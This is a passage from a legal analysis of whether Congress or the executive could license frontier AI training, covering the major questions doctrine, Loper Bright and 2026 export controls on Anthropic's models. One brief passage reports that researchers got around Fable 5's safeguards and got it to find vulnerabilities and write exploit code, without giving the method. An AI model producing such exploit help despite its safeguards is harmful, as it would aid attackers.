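Some scholars would give special treatment to statutes connected with international agreements, a narrower category than foreign affairs. *Major Questions About International Agreements*, in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, makes the fullest argument against applying either the major questions doctrine or the nondelegation doctrine to such statutes. Its main reason is that Congress can't dictate the result of a negotiation the way it can dictate what a domestic agency does, because other governments have to agree. If Congress fixed every term in advance, American negotiators would have nothing to trade.

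The article adds that a court could put the United States in breach of international law by striking down an agreement, or the statute behind it, because of a domestic interpretive rule. Other governments would then have less reason to trust American promises. The article also relies on the Court's long history of treating foreign relations as exceptional.

The argument about negotiation is convincing for laws that Congress passes before the talks begin, but the example statute would come after the treaty. By then Congress would know what the countries had agreed and could put it in the statute, as it does in clause 3 by naming the consortium. The need for flexibility would remain only where the treaty leaves matters for later. Governments might have to renegotiate the threshold as algorithms improve, or agree on when to end the monopoly. A broad delegation is easier to justify for those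 decisions, although clause 4 raises the separate problem of whether an international council may make them for the United States.

The tariff case also weakens the argument about America's reputation. The government told the Supreme Court that international agreements made in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion, and Kavanaugh warned that the ruling could unsettle trade deals with China, the United Kingdom and Japan. Roberts used the $15 trillion as evidence that the case raised a major question. A supporter of the article could fairly reply that Congress had not authorized those deals through IEEPA, whereas the AI treaty would have the Senate's consent and a statute to carry it out.

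An older case is closer to the example statute. In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and defined chemical weapons broadly enough to cover almost any harmful chemical. Prosecutors used the law against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread an arsenic compound where her husband's lover would touch it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court ruled for her because the text did not clearly indicate that Congress meant to reach local crimes, which states normally punish.

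The fact that the statute in Bond carried out a treaty did not lead the Court to read it more broadly. The case was about the powers of the states, and frontier training by a large company is hardly a local crime, so the ruling would not threaten clause 1. But it is a reason to doubt that judges would read an unclear phrase in an AI statute broadly just because the statute carries out a treaty.

### What kind of law is a training ban?

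The answer depends largely on what a court thinks the statute regulates. A training ban resembles a tariff in that the power to impose it comes from Congress. The president can negotiate an AI treaty, but nothing in the Constitution clearly lets him stop a company from running a computation in its own data centre. Truman could not seize the steel mills without a statute, even during the Korean War. Under Gorsuch's test, the major questions doctrine would therefore apply with nearly full force.

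The comparison has limits. Roberts wrote that the doctrine had particular force in the tariff case because taxation is a core power of Congress. A ban raises no money, but very high licence fees could bring that concern back. Gorsuch described an 1857 case in which Cahaba, Alabama, a town with the power to license liquor sellers, charged $1,000 for a licence. A court held that the fee amounted to a ban, which the town had no power to impose. Clause 1 avoids that result because Congress has imposed the ban itself, but a regulator would need explicit authority to set fees that high.

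Export control is a more favourable comparison for the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict what American companies send abroad for national security or foreign policy reasons. Del Terzo argues that the president has no independent power to stop a private company selling civilian products to foreigners, so broad controls on commercial chips could be vulnerable under Gorsuch's test. He thinks the president's role as commander in chief may give him some independent authority over technology with clear military uses. He considers government review of foreign investments safer because keeping a hostile state from buying a chip maker is plausibly part of national defence.

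If a court saw frontier training this way, Kavanaugh would set the major questions doctrine aside and Gorsuch might soften it. Thomas might allow a much broader delegation, since he holds that Congress can delegate its power over foreign trade. The government would have a good case if a company wanted to send a trained model overseas, or if a foreign state owned the developer. In 2026 the executive branch applied export controls to AI models under existing law. But clause 1 would also forbid an American company from training a model that never left its own servers and had only American customers. Nothing would be exported in that case, so the government would have to argue that the model was dangerous enough to count as a military matter wherever it was kept.

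Licensing most training runs is closest to ordinary industrial regulation, like the limits on power plants. The company, its computers and usually most of its staff are in the United States, and the penalty is domestic. On this view, the warning signs from *West Virginia v. EPA* apply as usual. Clauses 1 and 3 are explicit enough to pass anyway. But the word "update" in clause 2 would have to support a large cut without help from the foreign-affairs argument, and the government could not use the embargo case to excuse the lack of guidance in clause 5(a).

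A court could classify each of the statute's powers separately, since Gorsuch looks at the particular power in use and the regulator would use several. Admitting a laboratory run by an allied government, as part of a new agreement with that ally, would be close to diplomacy, but if the regulator admitted a commercial developer in California under the same clause, the decision would look much more like an ordinary licensing matter.

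Who decides may also matter, because the courts in these cases were lenient mostly toward the president, who commands the armed forces and negotiates with other countries. An independent commission that licenses data centres does neither. Congress could strengthen the foreign-affairs argument by requiring the president to approve each expansion of the licensing requirement, or to find that the expansion is consistent with the treaty and national security.

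The dispute over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, suggests that explicit legislation is more dependable than any of these arguments. Del Terzo recounts that courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the app under IEEPA because the Act does not let presidents restrict the flow of information. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The government claimed a threat to national security both times, but it won only after Congress had written the restriction into law. The challenge to the statute concerned free speech, so it did not test the limits on delegation.

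## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

Most disputes under a licensing statute would be about narrow questions, such as whether the law covers a particular training run. From 1984 to 2024, federal judges often had to accept the agency's answer when the statute was unclear. They now decide for themselves, unless Congress has given that decision to the agency.

### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so an owner could offset new pollution from one machine with cuts elsewhere on the site. The challengers argued that each machine was a separate source.

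The Supreme Court upheld the rule in two steps, first finding that Congress had not settled this precise question and then accepting EPA's reading as permissible. The justices later explained this deference as a presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a law that an agency administers, it means for the agency to resolve it.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024) illustrates how Chevron deference worked with a case about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the word "small" ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it ruled for the department without having to decide for itself whether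 a 3-horsepower motor is small.

Under Chevron, an agency could also change its reading of a statute. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted the Bush administration's reading of a law on broadband internet, and later administrations reversed that reading more than once without a new statute.

### The fishing case

Federal fisheries law allows the government to put observers on fishing boats, and it names three groups of vessels that must pay for them. Atlantic herring boats are in none of these groups, but in 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required them to hire their own observers when the government did not supply one. The agency estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. Two groups of fishing companies sued, and both lost in appeals courts that applied Chevron.

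The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep *Chevron*, so it never ruled on who should pay. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, overruled *Chevron*. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act requires judges to defer to agencies on policy choices and findings of fact, but does not require this on legal questions.

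Roberts also rejected Chevron's presumption that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it wants the agency to decide what it means. Congress may have been unable to settle the question or never thought of it, and neither shows that it wanted an agency to decide. Judges look for the best reading of an unclear law when no agency is involved, and Roberts saw no reason to do otherwise when one is. He wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". He left earlier decisions in place, including Chevron's ruling on the bubble.

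Because the ruling rests on a statute, Congress might be able to change it. Shortly before the decision, Bullock suggested that Congress could probably tell courts to defer to an agency's reading of particular provisions in an AI law. But Justice Thomas argued in a concurrence, excerpted in Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials* (2026), that Chevron also violated the Constitution by taking judicial power away from judges. The majority did not decide that point. A clause ordering judges to accept the regulator's interpretations could therefore be struck down, and Congress has a safer way to reach much the same result.

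### Kagan's question about AI

Justice Kagan used AI to defend Chevron at the January 2024 Supreme Court argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case to Loper Bright. She asked Roman Martinez, who represented one group of fishing companies, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill. The bill would contain many delegations but also leave gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want judges or an agency to fill those gaps once the normal methods of interpretation had run out.

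Martinez answered that Congress would want judges to find the best interpretation, as they do with any other statute. He said Congress could delegate some policymaking on AI, but courts had to interpret the law once Congress had written it. He called it a fiction that every statutory gap is a delegation, and cited an article Kagan had written two decades earlier.

She replied that "fictional" was just academic speak for "presumed". She argued that Congress knows judges are not competent to decide the questions AI will raise, whereas agency staff have expertise, consult the public and report to an elected president. "We don't even know what the questions are about AI," she said of the justices. Justice Gorsuch then asked whether anything in Martinez's argument required judges to make policy about AI. Martinez said no, because judges should decide only questions of law.

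Justice Jackson doubted that legal questions can be separated so neatly from policy questions, since many ambiguities are really policy choices. She is right about a term like "frontier model". A judge can work out whether Congress was concerned with a model's size or its abilities, but can't use a dictionary to determine how capable a model must be before it needs a licence.

Kagan returned to AI in her dissent, warning that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this probably somewhat overstated, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term. Her concern is still serious for gaps that nobody foresees, since legislators will give that instruction only for terms they expect to cause problems.

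### What Loper Bright kept

Roberts accepted that a statute, on its best reading, may leave a choice to the agency. Congress can do this by telling the agency to define a term. One nuclear safety law, for example, requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase. Congress can also authorize an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

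A judge who finds such a delegation checks that it is constitutional, decides how far it extends, and makes sure the agency made a reasoned decision within those limits. The judge no longer looks for the single best answer, but an agency that ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice would still lose for not making a reasoned decision.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) points out that this review works much like Chevron's second step. But it applies to fewer cases, because ambiguity used to be enough to trigger deference, and now a judge has to be persuaded that Congress meant to give the agency a choice. The major questions doctrine remains a separate test, so a word like "appropriate" may support an ordinary rule but not an enormous one.

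### Expertise and facts

Judges may still consider an agency's view of a statute when Congress has not delegated authority to the agency. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight of that view depends on the agency's thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. Roberts added that the view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Martinez said at oral argument that judges listen to the agency under both *Skidmore* and *Chevron*, but only *Chevron* required them to accept a reading that had not persuaded them.

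In practice, Skidmore seems to matter little. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court did not mention the case by name in the first year after Loper Bright. Goodwin and Holm found 49 lower-court cases in which judges looked for the best reading of the statute without finding any delegated discretion. Judges weighed the Skidmore factors in 15 of these, and agencies won eight of the 15, almost the same rate as across all 49. A few judges used the factors against an agency that had departed from its past practice.

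Agencies get much more deference on factual and technical judgments. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court ruled that the board's environmental review should have looked further into the extra drilling and refining the line would cause. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges interpret statutes independently but should defer substantially when an agency decides what to study and in how much detail, if its choices are reasonable and explained. The case concerned a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so a court might review a decision to fine a company or refuse it a licence more closely.

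The line between questions of fact and questions of law isn't always clear. Gas companies challenging an appliance efficiency rule asked the Supreme Court whether judges may defer to an agency when it applies a statute to undisputed facts. The government conceded error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*. In June 2026 the Court set aside the lower court's ruling for the government and sent the case back, leaving the question open.

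### One model under three rules

Suppose Congress had written the example statute without a number and required a licence to train a "frontier model". The regulator issues a rule that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any smaller model that reaches the same capability through later training. A developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for its initial run and another 2 × 10^25 on further training, in which software scores the model's attempts at hard problems and adjusts the model towards the successful ones. The total is below 10^26, but the finished model performs as well as models above that line. The regulator fines the developer for training it without a licence.

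Under Chevron, the developer would probably lose for the same reason as the motor manufacturers. "Frontier model" could refer to computing power or to ability, and the regulator's choice is reasonable.

Under Loper Bright, a judge would have to decide what the phrase means if Congress had not delegated that decision to the regulator. The regulator would argue that "frontier" naturally describes what a model can do, and that Congress was worried about dangerous abilities. The developer would reply that Congress required the licence before training. As *Legal Considerations* notes, a developer can estimate computing power in advance, but nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until after training. Congress is unlikely to have demanded a licence from people who could not know they needed one. This argument is strong for the initial run and weaker for later training, because by then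 the developer can test what it has built.

The judge would give weight to the regulator's evidence that the two models are equally capable, because that is a technical finding, but would follow the regulator's opinion of what Congress meant only as far as it was persuasive. The case could go either way, and the result would last. If the Supreme Court held that "frontier model" refers to computing power, the regulator could not adopt a capability test ten years later, however much the technology had changed, unless Congress amended the statute.

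Suppose Congress had added the words "as the regulator defines that term by rule". The judge would no longer choose between the two meanings. Capability is a plausible way to define a frontier, so the rule would fall within the delegation. The regulator would mainly have to explain how developers can tell in advance that they need a licence. The regulator would still lose if it defined every chatbot as a frontier model, because the word "frontier" has to exclude some models.

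| Rule | What the judge asks | Likely winner | Can the regulator change its definition later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron | Is the regulator's reading reasonable? | The regulator | Yes, to another reasonable reading |
| Loper Bright, no delegation | What is the best reading? | Uncertain | No, once the courts have settled the meaning |
| Loper Bright, definition delegated | Is the rule within the power Congress gave, and did the regulator justify it? | Probably the regulator | Yes, if it gives good reasons |

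The developer would win under clause 2 as it stands. Congress set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the regulator update only the number, so a capability test would fall outside the delegation. The regulator could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 for future runs, but that would also catch less capable models of the same size, and a more efficient developer could stay below the new threshold.

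### A definition in the statute or in a regulation?

According to *Legal Considerations*, a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency can change a definition in a regulation more easily and draw on more technical knowledge to do so. Many laws combine the two, with a general definition from Congress and a detailed one from the agency.

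Two earlier measures gave regulators very different amounts of discretion. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024. That wording would probably have applied to the developer above. The final version dropped the performance test and let a state agency change the computing threshold, but not the separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, gave regulators much more discretion. It told the Commerce Department to define, and regularly update, the "set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting duties, so the department could have replaced computing power with another measure.

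The history of export controls on supercomputers supports the looser approach. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, a problem that the power to update the number could not have solved, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

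A broad power lets unelected officials decide which models to regulate, and a late switch from computing power to capability as the test for regulation could itself raise a major question. Congress could reduce both risks by naming the measures the regulator may use, such as computing power and tested performance, and the dangers the definition should address.

Delegation also depends on how quickly the agency can issue rules. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to more than four years to issue a rule, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Mark and Scher warn that such timelines may be too slow for AI. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", as one did for decades when it issued weekly limits on farm produce, but they then have to defend that decision in court. Congress could avoid the dispute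 over good cause by writing a faster procedure into the statute.

### How appeals courts read express delegations

Goodwin and Holm studied 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after Loper Bright and found that judges accepted the agency's reading in 57% of them, compared with 77% under Chevron in an earlier study. Agencies did better where judges found that Congress had delegated discretion, winning 16 of 18 cases. That figure probably overstates how much delegation protects agencies, because a judge who thinks an agency has gone too far can also conclude that it had no discretion in the first place.

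The Sixth Circuit's *U.S. Dep’t of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (2026) shows how such a case proceeds. Federal law exempts some home carers from overtime pay, with the exemption's terms "defined and delimited" by the Secretary of Labor. In 1975 the Labor Department let home care agencies use the exemption, but it reversed itself in 2013 because home care had grown into a large industry. An Ohio company whose staff nearly all looked after their own relatives argued that the 2013 rule was invalid.

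The court upheld it. Following its own 2025 decision on a similar exemption, it held that "define" lets the department state what a term means and "delimit" lets it set the term's boundaries. The department's change of position did not matter, because the department had acknowledged it and given good reasons. The judges added that an agency without any delegation may not be free to change its position in this way. In January 2026 the Third Circuit had also upheld the department's power to exclude home care agencies, finding that Loper Bright supported the department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Home Health Care Company Stuck With $1.1 Million Wage Case Loss* (2026).

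An agency's power has limits even when Congress delegates it expressly. Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to describe what counts as an "extraordinary and compelling" reason for releasing a prisoner early. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Supreme Court held in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) that the commission could not count changes in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive as such a reason.

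The judges in the Ohio case also disagreed about how far a delegation extends. A second exemption, for live-in domestic workers, lacked the words "defined and delimited". Two of the three judges extended the department's power to it where the exemptions overlapped. Judge Bush objected that Congress had given the department power over particular terms, not over a group of workers. He would have reached the same result by applying the department's definition of "domestic service employment" wherever that phrase appeared.

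Bush went further on the general powers to issue "necessary" rules that many statutes contain. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *Express Delegation After Loper Bright*, report his view that these powers do not let an agency make any binding rules. Mulvey, who represented fishing companies in Loper Bright, supports that view, but the majority did not rule on it. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*, already build on it by advising challengers to attack any general grant first, and then to check that each rule is tied to a term the agency may define.

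An AI regulator could lose to that strategy if it defined "frontier model" under a general power to carry out the statute. Congress would do better to expressly authorize the regulator to define that term. It should also use the same term throughout the statute, because a power to define "frontier model" might not cover "advanced system" elsewhere.

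## Could the executive license frontier training under existing law?

No existing statute clearly lets the executive branch decide who may train a frontier model inside the United States. A president who didn't want to wait for Congress might still try to build a licensing system from existing laws, and in June 2026 the Trump administration went further in that direction than any before it. It used export law to restrict the two newest models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and Anthropic then took them offline for everyone. That order restricted who could use finished models, not who could train them.

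### Three candidate statutes

The administration relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for the export, reexport or "in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country. The department's regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

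All these words describe technology reaching a foreign place or a foreign person. If a company in Texas employs only citizens and permanent residents and trains a model on its own servers, it has exported nothing. If it employed foreign researchers, the department could require a license before they handled the model, which would slow the work. But the company could move those researchers to other projects and keep training.

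The closest thing to a federal control on training is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, issued in November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), one purpose is to stop those companies using American chips to train advanced models. The requirement depends on chips moving abroad or changing use there, so a chip maker doesn't need a licence to sell the same chips to an American developer in Ohio.

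The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the tariff case, lets a president who has declared an emergency "prohibit" the "use" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That would probably let the president stop a Chinese-owned company from training on American servers. Government lawyers could try to stretch it to American companies whose shareholders include a foreign investment fund, or whose chips belong to a foreign lender. But foreigners own shares in most large American companies, so on this reading a president could license almost any industry by declaring an emergency. The Supreme Court has just refused to find a power to impose tariffs in two other words of the Act, and it would be unlikely to find such a broad licensing power in "prohibit" and "use."

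The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the most promising wording. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. A president plainly could use it to give a military training run priority at a cloud provider. A bolder president might allocate every large data centre to the consortium, leaving nobody else with enough computing power for frontier training.

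Although data centres are facilities, the Act is about shortages. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. The case for the consortium is that too many people might train dangerous models, which is nearly the opposite of a shortage. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, so they would be a poor basis for a permanent monopoly.

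President Biden used a more modest part of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. His 2023 executive order used it to require companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results for models above an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could train any model under the order as long as it told the government. In 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and described it in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

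### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder.

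Under that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

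Anthropic released two models on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyberdefence could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

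On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials call this an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

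Two weeks of negotiations followed. On June 26, Lutnick let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and allowed access for their foreign employees and those of Anthropic, but Fable stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a general launch.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

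By then one of Anthropic's customers had sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute. No ruling was known by early December, and the withdrawal may have made the case moot.

Anthropic has also challenged the Pentagon in court for labelling it a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A California judge ruled for the company in August (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about export controls.

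Since the summer, the administration has stuck to cooperation and narrower rules. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In late September, AI companies signed an accord with the White House, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

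### Was access to Fable an export?

Three days after the letter, before its text was public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Its plausibility depended on what Commerce was trying to control. The best candidate was the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign staff.

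The government could also try to control a model's dangerous answers as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. Rozenshtein thought that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. He was much less sure that using a model over the internet was an export, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

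Bloomberg published the letter the next day. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, noted that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. That made the government's position harder, because to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Fable users get answers without seeing the weights or the code.

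Commerce could reply that a model's answers can be used to copy its abilities. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. The comparison works well for foreign nationals in the United States, but less well for users abroad, where the dispute is over whether the model itself, or only its answers, has crossed the border.

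The department's own record is a bigger problem. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked this power. But since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to find the best reading of "export" themselves, and an agency that contradicts its own published advice is unlikely to persuade them.

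Lutnick's two legal grounds have further weaknesses. One ground is a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but his letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. The other is a section of the statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section requires consultation and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed those steps.

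### The administration's case

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick defended the administration's export controls by writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented the controls as a reluctant last resort, saying that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable and that it had refused.

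In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence decision, doesn't need the approval of other departments. Congress gave the department a way to notify companies individually, and a fast procedure makes sense if a dangerous capability is already online, because foreign intelligence services could use it during months of public comment.

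Anthropic disputes how serious the danger was. It tested other models, including weaker ones that were already public, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit. On that evidence, removing Fable did little to hinder attackers. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees a serious argument for removing it, however. A government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so officials may act too late if they wait for proof that a model offers something new.

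A judge would probably give the government considerable deference on that question because it depends on technical evidence and national security. The legal objection would remain even if Lutnick was right about the risk, because a dangerous service offered over the internet isn't necessarily an export. The letter would be much easier to defend legally if it had covered only the weights, or only users in the listed countries.

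### Is this already a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides which models companies may release, when, and to whom, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank, which is usually critical of Trump, points to OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to the limits, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

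Kessler's testimony supports this account. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary programme, Kessler answered, according to S&P Global, that developers now understood his bureau could restrict their models if they did not take part.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the most dangerous models may need government approval, but calls this version arbitrary because officials acted after the release and had no published test for what was too dangerous. Anthropic takes a similar position. It supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

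The think tank also calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of the executive order signed ten days earlier. That is fair as a political criticism, but Lutnick could use export law without breaching the order if export law covered what he did. The order states only that its own section on frontier models doesn't authorize a licensing requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers.

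"De facto licensing" is a reasonable description of the pressure on companies, but the system lacks most legal features of a licensing system. No general rule specifies which models need approval, and developers have no application to file or decision to appeal. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that Congress should replace these improvised and possibly unlawful methods with a statute. He favours an amended version of the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would require audits and safety disclosures. The draft he discusses would not require a licence for training.

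### Why access is different from training

Export law becomes less useful the earlier in a model's life the government wants to intervene. Everything the government did in June happened after Anthropic had finished training. The letter did not tell Anthropic to stop developing models, and the company still had both models when the controls ended. The consortium proposal aims to stop anyone else from completing such a model.

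| What the company does | Could export law require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a data centre abroad | Probably, if Commerce places a control on them |
| Gives the weights to a foreign employee in California | Probably, as a deemed export of controlled technology |
| Answers questions from users abroad | Disputed |
| Answers questions from American citizens in the United States | No |
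| Trains a model in Texas with only American staff | No |

Even the strongest cases in the table now need new action from Commerce. The Biden administration put certain model weights on the control list in January 2025, in a rule that BIS never enforced. The November 2026 chip rule formally removed them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce could list weights again or send a company another letter, but neither step would make domestic training an export.

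The government might get further by bargaining. It could threaten to put export controls on a developer's models unless the developer asks for permission before each large training run. Anthropic has already made commitments about future releases under similar pressure, and a company that agrees to such terms is unlikely to challenge them in court.

This would be much harder to do for the consortium. A leading AI company gives up little by letting government testers in early to keep its foreign customers, but it would lose most of its future business if it gave up frontier training. It would have strong reason to sue, or to build reliable nationality checks and sell only to Americans. A developer training a model purely for its own use would have no foreign customers to lose.

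### An order that only the consortium may train

Suppose a president signs the consortium treaty and, without waiting for Congress, has the Commerce Department announce that nobody outside the consortium may train frontier models in the United States. Most judges could reject the order without relying on the major questions doctrine. Training a model on domestic servers isn't an export on any ordinary reading, and the emergency statute requires a foreign interest in the property. The president also has no clear constitutional power to close a data centre without a statute.

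The doctrine would matter more if the government relied on the power to "allocate" facilities, because that phrase is broad enough to argue over. The order would then have nearly all the features that counted against EPA in the power plant case. It would end the main business of several of the country's most valuable companies, and it would use a statute about defence supplies for a purpose nobody had found in it for more than seventy years. Congress has not passed the bills its members have proposed to restrict frontier AI. Opponents would also quote the June executive order, in which the administration disclaimed mandatory licensing, much as Roberts quoted EPA's budget request.

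The government would be less vulnerable on expertise than it was in the power plant case, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and examined Fable's safeguards. But that expertise doesn't give the department legal authority to decide who may train such models.

Government lawyers would stress the treaty and the threat to national security. Justice Kavanaugh might then set the major questions doctrine aside, but he would still need to find the power in the statute. In the tariff case he could point to a power to "regulate" imports, and tariffs apply to imports. It would be harder to find a power to permanently ban private research in a law about allocating scarce supplies.

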